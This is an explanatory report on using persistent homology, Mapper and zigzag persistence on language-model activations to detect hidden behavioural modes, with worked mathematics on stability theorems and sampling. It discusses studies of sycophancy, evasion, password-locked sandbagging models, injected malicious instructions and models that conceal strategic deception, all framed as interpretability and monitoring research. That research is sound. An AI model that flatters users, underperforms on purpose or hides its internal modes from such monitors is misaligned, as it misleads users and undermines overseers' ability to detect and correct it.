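# Can the global shape of activation space reveal hidden behavioural modes in language models?

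## What could a hidden behavioural mode look like inside a language model?

A large language model computes its answers through long lists of numbers, and a researcher can treat each list as the coordinates of a point in a space of thousands of dimensions. The points from many prompts form a cloud. Topological data analysis, a branch of applied mathematics, describes the shape of such clouds, including how many separate pieces they have and whether they branch or form rings. This report covers two of its tools. Persistent homology produces a persistence diagram, a list of the distance scales at which pieces and rings appear and vanish. Mapper draws the cloud as a graph of overlapping clusters.

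Some researchers hope that these tools can expose behavioural modes, which are recurring internal regimes that each go with a distinct kind of output, such as flattering the user or answering badly on purpose. So far researchers have mostly compared activations they had already sorted. No published study appears to have used either tool to find a sycophantic mode that nobody had labelled.

### Tokens, layers and activations

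A language model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and assigns each token a vector, meaning an ordered list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer rewrites every token's vector, mixing in information from the tokens before it. From the final token's vector at the last layer, the model calculates how probable each possible next token is. "Activation" here means the vector that the model computes at one layer for one token. (Some authors use the word for a single number in that vector, the output of one artificial neuron.)

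*The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models* (Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues, 2025) studied several open models, including Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. Both have 32 layers, and each layer represents each token as a vector of 4,096 numbers. A prompt of 1,024 tokens, the length used in the paper, produces 32 × 1,024 = 32,768 of these vectors, or activations, each a point in 4,096 dimensions. The distance between two points is calculated as it is in two dimensions, by subtracting one point's coordinates from the other's, squaring the differences, adding them up and taking the square root. Persistent homology needs only a table of these distances.

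### Three clouds with one name

The analyst chooses which points go into the cloud, and papers use "point cloud" for at least three different objects.

The most useful cloud for studying behavioural modes has one point per prompt. The researcher picks a layer, runs many prompts and keeps only the activation at each prompt's last token, when the model has processed the whole input. *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology* (Malhotra, Ambadkar and colleagues, 2026) uses such clouds, built from three sets of 250 prompts. *The Shape of Adversarial Influence* (Fay, García-Redondo and colleagues, 2025) draws samples of 4,096 activations each.

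The timing of the measurement also matters. Fay and colleagues take the activation at the end of the input, before the model has answered. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) takes it at the marker that closes the conversation, after the model has either given in to the user or kept its position. An activation taken there may reflect the agreeable text already in the conversation as much as the process that produced that text.

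Viswanathan and colleagues treat the tokens of a single prompt as the points, as does *TIPS* (2026), which computes persistence diagrams from the tokens of one question. A token cloud and a many-prompts cloud can behave in opposite ways. Viswanathan and colleagues found that shuffling a prompt's tokens raised the intrinsic dimension of its token cloud, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which the cloud extends around a typical point. Earlier work on many-prompts clouds had found that shuffling lowers it. The dimension is typically around 10 for the tokens of one prompt and around 40 for the last tokens of many prompts. A finding about one kind of cloud therefore gives little reason to expect the same of the other.

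In a neuron cloud, each point is a neuron. In a table with a row for every prompt and a column for every neuron, the rows are the points of the many-prompts cloud and the columns are the points of the neuron cloud. *Topological Data Analysis for Neural Network Analysis*, a 2023 survey by Ballester, Casacuberta and Escalera, describes a 2019 study by Corneanu and colleagues that built a neuron cloud by counting two neurons as close when their outputs correlated strongly, positively or negatively, across a set of inputs. A loop in that cloud reflects which neurons vary together. It does not pick out a group of responses, so it cannot by itself be a behavioural mode in the sense used here. Fay and colleagues use a neuron cloud alongside their many-prompts cloud, plotting each neuron's value at one layer against its value at another. The points can also be attention heads, the parts of a layer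 that set how much each token draws on the others, as in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026).

### Sycophancy, evasion and sandbagging

Sycophancy is sacrificing accuracy to agree with or flatter the user. For example, a user claims that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, and the model corrects this. The user insists without offering new evidence, and the model then says the user was right. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* calls this factual sycophancy and distinguishes it from opinion sycophancy, in which a model moves from a neutral position to endorsing the user's view as its own. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) also includes responses with no factual error if they affirm the user in place of independent judgement or a correction that was due, so warm praise for a hopeless business plan counts. The choice of definition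 affects any experiment on activations because it determines which responses are labelled sycophantic.

A model is evasive when it could answer a question but instead refuses, deflects or stays vague. For example, a model that has the relevant facts might respond to a question about mixing a medicine with alcohol by saying that everyone's body is different. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a taxonomy of deception in which the nearest category is omission, the failure to provide relevant true information. All 50 benchmarks surveyed in the paper test for fabricated content but only 18% test for omission, so researchers have less to start from when they need labelled examples of evasion.

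Sandbagging is deliberately performing below one's ability. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests for it, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes it as strategic underperformance during evaluations. Fay and colleagues fine-tuned two models (trained them further on a narrow task) to suppress their abilities on a set of test questions unless the prompt contained a password. The researchers, not the models, chose this underperformance. Such models are convenient stand-ins, but a model that came to underperform without anyone training it to might look different inside.

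### What "hidden" can mean

A mode may be hidden because it leaves little or no trace in the output. In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) gave Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, 948 situations involving social pressure. They repeated each situation under instructions for three sycophantic personas, one agreeing out of warmth, one to win approval and one to avoid conflict. Linear probes, simple classifiers trained on the activations, distinguished the personas without error at every layer examined. A second language model, which saw only the text and chose among five conditions, was right 57.8% of the time.

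Jain and colleagues present that figure as a sign that the outputs are highly similar. But guessing among five options would score 20%, so the judge could tell a good deal from the text. The conflict-avoidant persona is the convincing example of similar outputs, since the judge recognised it only 18.7% of the time.

How much information is missing from the text also seems to depend on the model. In *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026), probes on activations beat text-only classifiers by 15.2 percentage points for a Llama model. For two Qwen models, the advantage was 3 to 5 points for strong sycophancy and disappeared when the threshold was low. Sometimes the output does change, but a crude measure misses it. Malhotra and colleagues fine-tuned three base models (models without prior instruction training), and the shape of their activation clouds changed while refusal rates on harmful prompts stayed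 near 2–3%. However, the models' next-token probabilities also shifted.

In a second sense, "hidden" means only that no researcher has labelled the mode. The evasive answers may be visible in a log of a million conversations that nobody has sorted. An exploratory method would be most valuable in this case.

In the strongest sense, a hidden mode is one that the model itself conceals. Shi and colleagues show why this is hard to identify, using the example of a model that wrongly tells a user that a supplement has strong clinical evidence behind it. The model may produce the same sentence because it lacks the facts, because training rewarded agreement, or because it has an objective that the false belief serves. To call the deception strategic, Shi and colleagues require evidence that the system pursues an objective, represents misleading the recipient as a way to advance it, and selects its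 output on that basis. An unusual shape in activation space would not establish any of these, though it might show a researcher where to look.

### Four forms a mode could take

To define components and loops, two terms from topology, we join every pair of points that are closer together than a chosen distance. A component is a group of points linked by chains of these joins, with no join to any point outside the group. A loop is a closed chain of joins around an empty middle. As the chosen distance grows, joins across the middle eventually fill it in and the loop disappears. In a persistence diagram, H0 records the components and H1 records the loops.

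In the simplest case, a mode could shift the model's activations by about the same vector *v* whenever the model is in it, so that *x* becomes *x* + *v*. This preserves the distances between the shifted activations, because (*x* + *v*) − (*y* + *v*) = *x* − *y*. The persistence diagram of the shifted cloud is therefore identical to that of the original, however large the shift. A linear probe would find the shift easily. Mapper might show it if the filter, the quantity Mapper uses to slice the data, happened to increase along *v*, because the mode's activations would then collect at one end of the graph.

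If the shift is large compared with the spread of the points, the mode becomes a separate cluster with a gap around it. H0 is the right summary for this because the two clusters remain separate components until the joining distance spans the gap. Mapper would tend to draw them as two disconnected pieces. Athreya and Rosen (2025) use only H0 for this reason in *HOLE*, a tool for inspecting neural network classifiers. They point out that a loop would describe the shape of one class's cloud, not whether that class is separate from the others.

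Whether a mode forms a cluster can depend on how the researcher prepares the data. In the raw activations that Jain and colleagues studied, two personas facing the same situation had a cosine similarity of about 0.99, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way. One persona facing two different situations scored almost the same, so a separate cluster for each persona would be hard to find. For every situation, Jain and colleagues then subtracted the activation the model produced under a neutral instruction. They ran k-means, a clustering algorithm that is given the number of groups but no labels, on the results, and it recovered the groups perfectly. Even so, the silhouette score, which measures how compact and well separated clusters are, peaked at 0.365 out of a maximum of 1.

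A mode might instead appear as a branch or a loop in the cloud as a whole. Evasive answers could split off gradually from ordinary ones as questions become more sensitive, without leaving a gap. Mapper suits such a branch better than a persistence diagram. A Y-shaped cloud and a straight line are both single components without loops, so the prominent features of H0 and H1 do not distinguish them. A large loop should appear in H1 and, with suitable settings, in a Mapper graph.

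Ballester and colleagues describe examples from TopoAct, a Mapper-based tool by Rathore and colleagues. In an image-recognition network, one fork separated activations for animal legs from those for distorted faces, and a loop of six nodes linked the body parts of dogs, foxes and other animals. In BERT, an early language model, branches seemed to separate the contextual meanings of similar words. These structures all reflect content, and behaviours such as evasion may or may not produce similar ones.

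Finally, the mode's cloud could have a different internal shape, whether or not it sits apart from the rest. If a model evaded every awkward question in much the same way, the evasive activations might crowd together while the candid ones spread out. Fay and colleagues report a difference of this general kind, which they call topological compression. When the input contained a hidden malicious instruction, the activations lay further apart, and the cloud had fewer loops, which formed at larger scales and lasted longer. They report a consistent signature for the password-locked models. Persistence diagrams are well suited to this form if the researcher computes one for each group, because a diagram of the pooled cloud mixes the features of both.

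### Comparing labelled clouds and discovering an unlabelled mode

To compute one persistence diagram per group, a researcher must first sort the prompts or responses into groups. The researcher then builds a point cloud from each group and checks whether the summaries differ. Fay and colleagues did this with clean and manipulated inputs. They summarised each batch's diagram in 41 numbers and dropped those that largely duplicated others. A simple classifier using the remaining numbers separated the two conditions perfectly on held-out data. Each item it classified was a batch of 4,096 activations, all from the same condition. The result shows that the condition affects the geometry, but not that anyone could have found the condition by looking at the geometry.

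Discovery starts from a single cloud of activations with different behaviours mixed together. The method has to propose a group of points, and the researcher then has to read the corresponding responses and work out what, if anything, they have in common. Activations also depend on topic, language, prompt length and other factors, so a group may reflect one of these instead of a behaviour. A cluster of French prompts is as real a component as a cluster of flattering responses, and is probably much easier to find.

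The clustering by Jain and colleagues falls somewhere between the two. The algorithm used no labels, but the researchers wrote the personas, set the number of clusters, and subtracted the activations of a neutral version of each prompt. Ordinary conversations have no neutral version. A researcher could create one by rerunning each conversation under a neutral instruction, but would have to decide what counts as neutral. Even in this experiment, it was doubtful that the neutral prompts were neutral, because at layer 18 about 85% of the neutral activations' nearest neighbours among the three modes belonged to the conflict-avoidant persona.

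## How does persistent homology measure the shape of a set of activations?

Persistent homology works from a table of the distances between every pair of points. For 1,000 activations, the table has 499,500 distances, whether each activation has three coordinates or 4,096.

### From distances to a diagram

The analyst raises the joining distance *t* from zero and draws an edge between any two points at distance *t* or less. Three points with edges between every pair are filled in with a triangle, four with a solid tetrahedron, and so on. The result at each *t* is a Vietoris-Rips complex, and the growing sequence of complexes is the Vietoris-Rips filtration. Nothing is removed from the complex as *t* rises, so each component or loop has one birth and at most one death.

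Six points on a line, at 0, 1, 2, 10, 11 and 12, form six components at *t* = 0. At *t* = 1 four edges appear, and each merges two components, which leaves two groups of three. The groups stay separate until *t* = 8, when an edge between 2 and 10 joins them. At every merger one component dies and the other continues, so the finite deaths in H0 are 1, 1, 1, 1 and 8. The last component never dies. The five finite lifetimes can be drawn as four short bars and one long bar, whose length equals the gap between the two groups.

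Points on a line form no loops, but the corners of a square can illustrate H1. If the sides have length 1, neighbouring corners are 1 apart and opposite corners are √2 (about 1.414) apart. At *t* = 1, the sides appear and form a loop around an empty middle. At *t* = √2, the diagonals appear, filled triangles cover the middle, and the loop dies. A persistence diagram shows this loop as a point with birth 1 and death √2. Features that die soon after birth lie close to the line where birth equals death.

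The square's loop is short-lived because four points outline a circle poorly. Twelve points spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1 give a loop that appears at about 0.52 and dies at about 1.73, more than three times its birth scale.

Software finds loops using linear algebra. In any graph, the number of independent closed paths equals the number of edges, minus the number of points, plus the number of components. The square at *t* = 1 has 4 − 4 + 1 = 1 such path. Adding the diagonals raises the number to 6 − 4 + 1 = 3, but it also creates four filled triangles, and all three paths can be formed by combining the triangles' outlines. H1 counts only independent closed paths that can't be formed this way, so its count falls from one to zero.

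### What the H0 bars measure

Computing H0 is equivalent to a much older calculation, finding a minimum spanning tree. A spanning tree of a point cloud is a set of edges that connects all the points without forming a closed path, and the minimum spanning tree is the one with the smallest total length. Kruskal's algorithm, published in 1956, finds it by going through the possible edges from shortest to longest and keeping each edge that connects two separate components. H0 deaths occur at exactly these edges, so the finite H0 deaths are the edge lengths of the minimum spanning tree, as *Topological Residual Asymmetry for Bivariate Causal Direction* (2026) proves in an appendix. For the six points on a line, the tree consists of the five gaps between neighbours.

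According to the same appendix, some authors grow a ball around each point and record the radius at which the balls touch, which is half the distance between the points. With this convention, the six points would have four deaths at 0.5 and one at 4. Two papers can therefore report death values that differ by a factor of two for the same data.

The deaths are also the heights at which single-linkage clustering merges groups. This method repeatedly merges the two groups with the smallest distance between their closest members. Mémoli and Singhal (2019), in *A Primer on Persistent Homology of Finite Metric Spaces*, give an example with points *a*, *b* and *c*, where *a* and *b* are 0.4 apart, *b* and *c* 0.6, and *a* and *c* 0.7. Points *a* and *b* merge at 0.4, and *c* joins them at 0.6. The distance of 0.7 has no effect, because *a* and *c* are already in the same group. Mémoli and Singhal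 describe persistent homology as a generalisation of hierarchical clustering. It also tracks loops and higher-dimensional holes.

The H0 diagram records when groups merge but not which points they contain, so in that respect it holds less information than the clustering. Points at 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 12 have the same H0 diagram as the two groups of three, because their gaps are also 1, 1, 1, 1 and 8, but here the long bar comes from a single outlier. To look for an unlabelled mode, an analyst would have to cut the longest edge of the spanning tree and count the responses on each side, which is single-linkage clustering.

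The mean H0 death measures spacing, since it equals the total length of the spanning tree divided by its number of edges. For the six points it is 12/5 = 2.4. In the compression result described above, Fay and colleagues used the mean H0 death to represent a large group of their 41 summary numbers that rose and fell together. It ranked first in every layer as a marker of the difference between clean and manipulated inputs. So the leading "topological" signal was largely that activations lay further from their neighbours when the input contained an injected instruction.

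Fay and colleagues caution that this does not make the loops irrelevant. Each new edge either merges two components or closes a path into a loop, so deaths in H0 and births in H1 are closely linked. The linear classifiers they use for comparison work on single activations, while their own classifier works on batches. The comparison does not show whether a simpler measure of spacing, such as the average distance to the nearest neighbour, would separate the batches equally well.

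### Distances between diagrams

To compare two diagrams, the analyst pairs the points of one with the points of the other. The gap between two paired points is the difference in their births or the difference in their deaths, whichever is larger. Diagrams may have different numbers of points, so a point can also go unpaired. Its gap is then half its lifetime, which is the gap between it and the nearest point on the diagonal. Each matching has a largest gap, and the bottleneck distance is the smallest value this largest gap can take across all matchings. The *q*-Wasserstein distance uses every gap in a matching. It is the *q*-th root of the sum of the gaps' *q*-th powers, for the matching that makes this result smallest.

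The two distances can rank changes differently. In the line example, moving the second group one unit closer to the first changes the H0 deaths from 1, 1, 1, 1, 8 to 1, 1, 1, 1, 7. Doubling the spacing inside both groups but keeping the gap at 8 changes them to 2, 2, 2, 2, 8 instead. The bottleneck distance from the original is 1 in both cases. The 1-Wasserstein distance is 1 in the first case and 4 in the second, because four bars each changed by 1. An analyst interested in one prominent gap or loop may prefer the bottleneck distance, which also has the simplest guarantee in the stability theorems of the next section. Wasserstein distances respond more to many small changes throughout a cloud.

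Gupta and Shenk (2026), in *Time in the Residual Stream*, applied both to seven language models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. They used prompts describing situations with time horizons from one day to 500 years, and compared the diagrams for the shortest and longest horizons at every layer. When the prompts named the time scale explicitly, the Wasserstein distance in H1 peaked between 20% and 32% of the way through the network in all seven models. The researchers chose the two groups in advance, so this compares labelled clouds.

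Births and deaths are distances, so doubling every activation doubles them and the distances between diagrams. Gupta and Shenk found that the average length of the activation vectors grew with depth by factors of 5 to 192, depending on the model. A diagram distance that rises through the layers may reflect only this growth. Their H1 distance fell by 37% to 79% from its peak towards the output while the vectors were getting longer, so growth cannot explain the fall.

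### Turning diagrams into numbers

Most statistical methods need a fixed-length list of numbers for each item, but the number of points in a diagram varies. Analysts therefore work with summaries of diagrams, as Ballester and colleagues explain. The simplest are the number of bars, the mean birth and death, and total persistence, which is the sum of the finite bar lengths. The number of finite H0 bars gives no information about shape, because it is always one less than the number of activations. Fay and colleagues also include quartiles, standard deviations and the ratios between births and deaths. These ratios do not change when all the activations are scaled by the same factor.

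Persistence entropy measures how evenly the total persistence is spread over the bars. If the finite bars have lengths ℓ₁ to ℓₙ, each bar's share is *p*ᵢ = ℓᵢ / (ℓ₁ + … + ℓₙ), and the entropy is

*E* = −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ.

In the line example, four bars each have 1/12 of the total length and the fifth has 8/12, so *E* is about 1.10, or ln 3. Five equal bars would give ln 5, about 1.61. A low value means a few long bars make up most of the total length. Like the ratios, entropy doesn't depend on overall scale, but its maximum rises with the number of bars, so it is only comparable between clouds with similar numbers of points. Malhotra and colleagues use the H0 version to track a model through fine-tuning.

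Other summaries keep more of the diagram's information. A Betti curve records how many bars include each threshold. In the line example, the H0 curve is six below 1, two from 1 up to 8, and one from 8 onward. A persistence image places a small smooth bump on every point of the diagram and records the bumps' total height on a grid.

The choice of summary can matter a good deal. In *HalluZig*, Samaga, Gonzalez Arroyo and Dey (2026) tried three summaries in a detector of hallucinations, meaning false or unsupported content that a model presents as fact. They measured the chance that the detector would score a random hallucinated passage above a random accurate one, where guessing gives 50%. For Llama-2-7b, on one set of human-labelled passages, persistence images reached 82.1%, persistence entropy 75.7% and Betti curves 74.7%. A paper that tries many summaries and reports the best should correct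 for that selection.

### Why researchers work with samples

H0 takes little computation because a spanning tree is enough. Loops take far more, since the calculation must determine when triangles fill them. A cloud of 4,096 activations has about 8.4 million pairs and 11.4 billion possible triangles. Fay and colleagues' test set has more than 62,000 examples, which would make roughly 40 trillion triangles. Programs such as Ripser++, which they used, can avoid much of this work, but the computation required still rises steeply with the number of points.

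Fay and colleagues therefore drew 64 random samples of 4,096 activations for each condition at each layer. That makes 262,144 draws per condition, several times the size of the whole test set, so the training and held-out batches must have shared many activations. This overlap makes perfect accuracy on the held-out batches weaker evidence than perfect accuracy on fresh prompts would be, though it does not create a difference between clean and manipulated inputs.

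Sampling is a more serious problem for discovery. If 0.5% of a model's responses belong to an unlabelled mode, a sample of 4,096 responses will contain about 20 from that mode, and a sample of 250 one or two. In the smaller sample, the mode would look like an outlier, if it were visible at all. Sample size also affects the summaries directly, because points usually lie closer together when there are more of them. Clouds should therefore have the same number of points when their mean H0 deaths are compared.

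### Following prompts from layer to layer

The method described so far treats each layer separately, so the diagrams for two layers can be identical even if the prompts have completely regrouped between them. Zigzag persistence, which Carlsson and de Silva introduced in 2010, can detect such regrouping. Its bars show how long a feature survives across layers rather than across distance thresholds.

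Gardinazzi, Viswanathan and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Topological Features in Large Language Models*, build such a zigzag from the last-token activations of many prompts. At each layer they connect every prompt to its *k* nearest neighbours, usually with *k* = 4, and fill in triangles and larger simplices as before. Neighbours change between layers, so some connections disappear, which the ordinary method cannot handle. They therefore insert an intermediate step between every two consecutive layers that contains only the connections present in both. The sequence then alternates between losing and gaining connections, and the algebra can still assign each component or loop a first and a last layer.

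Suppose that six prompts form the groups ABC and DEF at one layer and ABD and CEF at the next. Each layer has two components. The intermediate step keeps only the connections A–B and E–F. Zigzag persistence produces one bar that runs through both layers, one that ends at the first and one that begins at the second. If the groups had stayed the same, two bars would have run through both layers.

The graph depends only on the ranking of neighbours, so the growth in vector length that Gupta and Shenk measured does not affect it if all the vectors grow by the same factor. However, the graph does not record the width of a gap, so two groups that are barely separate can give the same graph as two that are far apart. When *k* = 4, every prompt is connected to four others, so a mode with fewer than five prompts cannot form its own component.

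The paper, which first circulated in 2024, reported four phases. Prompts changed their relative positions quickly in the early layers and settled into long-lived relations in the middle ones. The model then refined these relations in a transition phase, before rearranging the prompts again near the output. A follow-up, *Zigzag Persistence of Large Language Models Representations* (Gardinazzi, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026), found three phases in newer models (Llama-3.1, OSS-20B and Phi-4) on a set of movie reviews: early change, a stable middle and a final reorganisation. The broad pattern therefore has more support than the exact number of phases.

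These phases are properties of layers. The two descriptors in the follow-up are the rate at which new features appear at each layer and how long features persist. Neither shows which prompts make up a feature, so neither could pick out a group of evasive answers.

Gardinazzi and colleagues used the method mainly to decide which layers to remove from a model. In the follow-up, removing blocks of layers from the stable region preserved performance on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. *Topology-Aware Layer Pruning for Large Vision-Language Models* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to models that process images as well as text, using tokens as the points. At a pruning ratio of 50%, the pruned LLaVA-NeXT kept 91.6% of its original performance across a set of benchmarks, slightly more than the 90.9% kept by the best competing method.

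Samaga and colleagues applied zigzag persistence to attention instead of activations. Their points are the tokens of a passage, connected wherever attention is strong, and the step between two layers contains every connection found in either. Using persistence images, their detector scored 82% to 83% on three models, compared with 68% to 72% for an earlier attention-based detector. Like the comparisons of clouds, it was trained on labelled passages.

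In *Topological Signatures of Context-Level Reliability in TabPFN*, Hu and Ghelichi (2026) applied the method to a transformer that makes predictions from tables. They found a limit on loop counts that would also apply to language models. A graph connecting each of *N* points to its *k* nearest neighbours can contain at most about (*k* − 1)*N* independent loops. As they made the prediction task harder, the number of loops tripled with 300 points but less than doubled with 5,000, because the larger graph was already close to its limit on easy tasks. A loop count that stays flat between two conditions may therefore mean only that the graph could not contain more loops.

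## What do the stability theorems guarantee, and what do they leave open?

Rounding shifts activations slightly, and running the same model on different hardware can too. The stability theorems guarantee that such shifts change a persistence diagram only slightly, as long as every point in the cloud moves only a little. The theorems leave open whether the diagram has anything to do with behaviour.

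### Bounds for functions and for point clouds

Cohen-Steiner, Edelsbrunner and Harer (2005), in *Stability of Persistence Diagrams*, proved the first theorem of this kind, and the journal version followed in 2007. It applies to functions. Let *f* assign a height to every location in a space. As a threshold *t* rises, the set of locations with height at most *t* grows, and persistent homology records its components and loops as it would those of a growing complex. If *g* is a second function on the same space, then

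*B*(*f*, *g*) ≤ max |*f*(*x*) − *g*(*x*)|,

where *B* is the bottleneck distance between the two diagrams. If two height maps of a valley never disagree by more than 2 metres, their diagrams are at most 2 metres apart. The conditions are mild: both functions must be continuous, the homology may change at only finitely many heights, and it must be possible to build the space from finitely many triangles or their higher-dimensional equivalents.

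For point clouds, the corresponding theorem is in Chazal, de Silva and Oudot (2012), in *Persistence stability for geometric complexes*. Take two clouds *X* and *Y*, and pair every point of each with at least one point of the other. The distortion of the pairing is the largest difference between a distance in *X* and the distance between the partners in *Y*. The Gromov-Hausdorff distance, *GH*, is half the smallest distortion that any pairing achieves. For Vietoris-Rips filtrations,

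*B*(*X*, *Y*) ≤ 2 *GH*(*X*, *Y*).

The two and the half cancel, so the diagram moves no further than the pairwise distances change under the best pairing.

If every point moves by at most δ, the distance between any two points changes by at most 2δ, and so the diagram also moves by at most 2δ. For example, if two points 10 units apart each move 1 unit directly away from the other, the H0 death rises from 10 to 12, which is the largest change the bound allows. The number of dimensions does not appear in the bound, but it affects δ. If rounding changes each of an activation's 4,096 coordinates by up to 0.001, the activation can move by up to √4096 × 0.001 = 0.064, and the diagram by up to 0.128. Noise that is negligible in each coordinate can therefore matter in total, as the next section explains.

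### The interleaving proof

Chazal, de Silva and Oudot compare the two complexes at slightly different thresholds. If a pairing has distortion ε, points of *X* within *t* of each other have partners in *Y* within *t* + ε of each other. Every edge or triangle in the complex of *X* at threshold *t* therefore has a counterpart in the complex of *Y* at *t* + ε, and the same holds with *X* and *Y* swapped. Two filtrations related in this way are called ε-interleaved.

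If a loop in *X* appears at scale *b* and dies at *d*, more than 2ε later, its counterpart in *Y* is present by *b* + ε and lasts at least until *d* − ε. If triangles filled the counterpart at some scale *s* below *d* − ε, carrying them back to *X* would fill the original loop by *s* + ε, which is less than *d*. But the original loop is still open at that scale.

A loop that lasts less than 2ε may vanish. Its bar then goes unpaired, but the gap for an unpaired bar is half its lifetime, so it cannot raise the bottleneck distance above ε. An algebraic theorem completes the proof by showing that a single matching can keep every gap within ε. The proof for functions starts from the same observation, that wherever *f* is at most *t*, *g* is at most *t* + ε.

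### What one outlier can do

Adding the point 6 to the line example 0, 1, 2, 10, 11, 12 splits the wide gap in two, so two H0 bars of length 4 replace the bar of length 8.

The diagram moves exactly as far as the theorem allows. We can match the new point, 6, with the old point 2. Moving from 2 to 6 changes the distance to 2 from 0 to 4, the distance to 10 from 8 to 4, and every other distance by 4, so the distortion is 4. The bottleneck distance is also 4, because the bar of length 8 must either pair with a bar of length 4 or go unpaired, and both give a gap of 4.

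Larger groups would not help. With 500 points from 0 to 2 and 500 from 10 to 12, a single point at 6 would still halve the long bar, and seven points, one at each whole number from 3 to 9, would leave no bar longer than 1. One extra point can also make a loop die earlier. The loop of twelve points around a circle of radius 1 dies at about 1.73, but with a point added at the centre it dies at 1.

Chazal, Fasy and colleagues (2014) write in *Robust Topological Inference* that "even one outlier is deadly." The ordinary distance function has a breakdown point of zero, meaning that an arbitrarily small share of bad points can ruin the result. In a study of behavioural modes, these points can be valid data. A model that evades some questions and answers others will probably give a few half-evasive answers, and their activations may well lie between those of evasive and direct answers.

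### Which summaries inherit stability

Analysts mostly work with numbers computed from a diagram, and not all of these are as stable as the diagram. The length of the longest bar is stable, since it changes by at most twice the bottleneck distance. The mean H0 death, the leading measure in the experiment by Fay and colleagues, is also stable if the number of points stays the same. When no point moves by more than δ, no edge of the old minimum spanning tree lengthens by more than 2δ. The new minimum spanning tree cannot have a greater total length than the old tree measured at the new positions, so the mean rises by at most 2δ. Swapping the old and new positions in this argument shows that the mean also falls by at most 2δ.

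The stability theorems do not limit how much the number of bars can change. Consider a cloud of four activations, with two at one point and two at another point 1 unit away. This cloud has no loops. Moving the members of each pair 0.01 apart, in the same direction perpendicular to the line between the points, produces a thin rectangle with a loop that appears at 1 and dies at about 1.00005. A cloud with a thousand such arrangements would gain at least a thousand loops, while its diagram would move by no more than 0.01. A loop count that includes very short bars can therefore be the result of tiny shifts alone.

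Persistence entropy can also change a lot when the diagram barely changes. A diagram with one bar of length 1 has an entropy of 0. Adding a thousand bars of length 0.001 moves the diagram by a bottleneck distance of only 0.0005 but raises the entropy to about 4.1. The stability theorem alone therefore does not guarantee that the entropy changes Malhotra and colleagues report during fine-tuning reflect large changes in the diagram.

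The stability of the persistence landscape, another popular summary, depends on how the analyst compares two landscapes. Each bar becomes a tent centred on the bar's midpoint and half as high as the bar is long. The first landscape function follows the highest tent at every scale, the second follows the second highest, and so on. The heights of two landscapes never differ by more than the bottleneck distance, but the area between them can be much larger. For example, a bar from 0 to 100 and a bar from 0 to 99 are only 1 apart, but their tents differ by 1 everywhere from 50 to 99, so the area between them is at least 49. Skraba and Turner (2020) used examples of this kind in *Wasserstein Stability for Persistence Diagrams* to show that area-type comparisons of landscapes have no general stability guarantee.

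### Stability in Wasserstein distance

Many summaries, including persistence images, add up a contribution from every bar. A bound on the largest gap doesn't control these sums, because thousands of small gaps can add up to a large change. Skraba and Turner prove that the change in such a sum can be bounded by a constant multiple of the *q*-Wasserstein distance between diagrams only if *q* = 1. For example, a hundred copies of a bar contribute a hundred times as much as one copy, but are only ten times as far from the empty diagram in 2-Wasserstein distance. Persistence images are stable in 1-Wasserstein distance.

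That helps only if small changes in the data cause small changes in 1-Wasserstein distance. Skraba and Turner prove such a bound for point clouds, with a constant that depends on how many births and deaths a single moving point can affect. For H0 this number has a limit in every dimension, although the known limit grows exponentially with the dimension. For H1 it is at most 18 in the plane but has no limit in three or more dimensions. Their counterexample arranges thin rectangles around a sphere with one point at its centre. Each rectangle is a loop, and edges from the central point fill all the loops at nearly the same scale, so moving that point changes the death of every loop.

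A constant does exist if the analyst fixes a maximum number of points, but for H1 and clouds of 250 activations it is about 2 billion. The theorem therefore gives no useful guarantee for the H1 Wasserstein distances that Gupta and Shenk measured between time horizons. Those distances may still be stable, but the evidence has to come from repeated experiments. Skraba and Turner also warn that researchers often miscite an older Wasserstein theorem about functions. Common mistakes are using it with *q* = 1 or 2 for high-dimensional data and applying it to Vietoris-Rips filtrations.

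### What a larger sample converges to

A study of activations uses a sample of prompts, so it matters how close the sample's diagram is to the one that unlimited data would give. Chazal, Glisse and colleagues (2013), in *Optimal rates of convergence for persistence diagrams in Topological Data Analysis*, answer this for *n* independent draws from a distribution. They assume that the probability of landing within *r* of any possible point is at least *a* × *r*ᵇ (or 1, once that product exceeds 1), where *a* and *b* are constants and *b* acts as a dimension. The expected bottleneck distance from the limiting diagram is then at most

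*C* × (ln *n* / *n*)^(1/*b*),

where *C* depends only on *a* and *b*. No other method can improve on this rate by more than a logarithmic factor.

When *b* is large, more data helps very little. With *b* = 40, roughly the intrinsic dimension of many-prompts clouds, going from 250 activations to 4,096 lowers the bound by only 6%, compared with 70% for *b* = 2. The bound is a worst case, so a large gap between two groups may be clear long before the whole diagram has converged. Still, the theorem guarantees little about the fine detail of an activation cloud.

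The limiting diagram depends on which activations are possible, not on how common they are. In the limit, a mode with 0.5% of the responses counts as much as one with half of them, but rare responses that lie between modes count as well. Suppose that one response in 10,000 lies halfway between two groups. A sample of 250 has a 2.5% chance of including such a response, and a sample of 4,096 has a 34% chance. With enough data, one is almost certain to appear and halve the bar that marks the gap, so a larger sample can hide a mode that a smaller one would have shown, even though the groups are as distinct as before.

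Chazal, Fasy and colleagues (2014), in *Subsampling Methods for Persistent Homology*, propose drawing many small subsamples and averaging their landscapes. If one response in 1,000 is an outlier, about 90% of subsamples of 100 will contain no outliers. The paper proves that the average landscapes of two distributions differ in height by at most *m*^(1/*p*) times the *p*-Wasserstein distance between the distributions, where *m* is the subsample size. For *p* = 1, this factor is 100 for subsamples of 100 and 4,096 for samples as large as those of Fay and colleagues. Smaller subsamples give a stronger guarantee, but they are more likely to miss a rare mode.

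### Making the diagram less sensitive to outliers

Another remedy keeps all the data and changes the distance function. When balls grow around the data points, a location joins the set once it is close enough to its nearest data point, so a single stray point is enough to add a whole neighbourhood. The distance to a measure instead uses the root mean square distance to the *k* nearest points.

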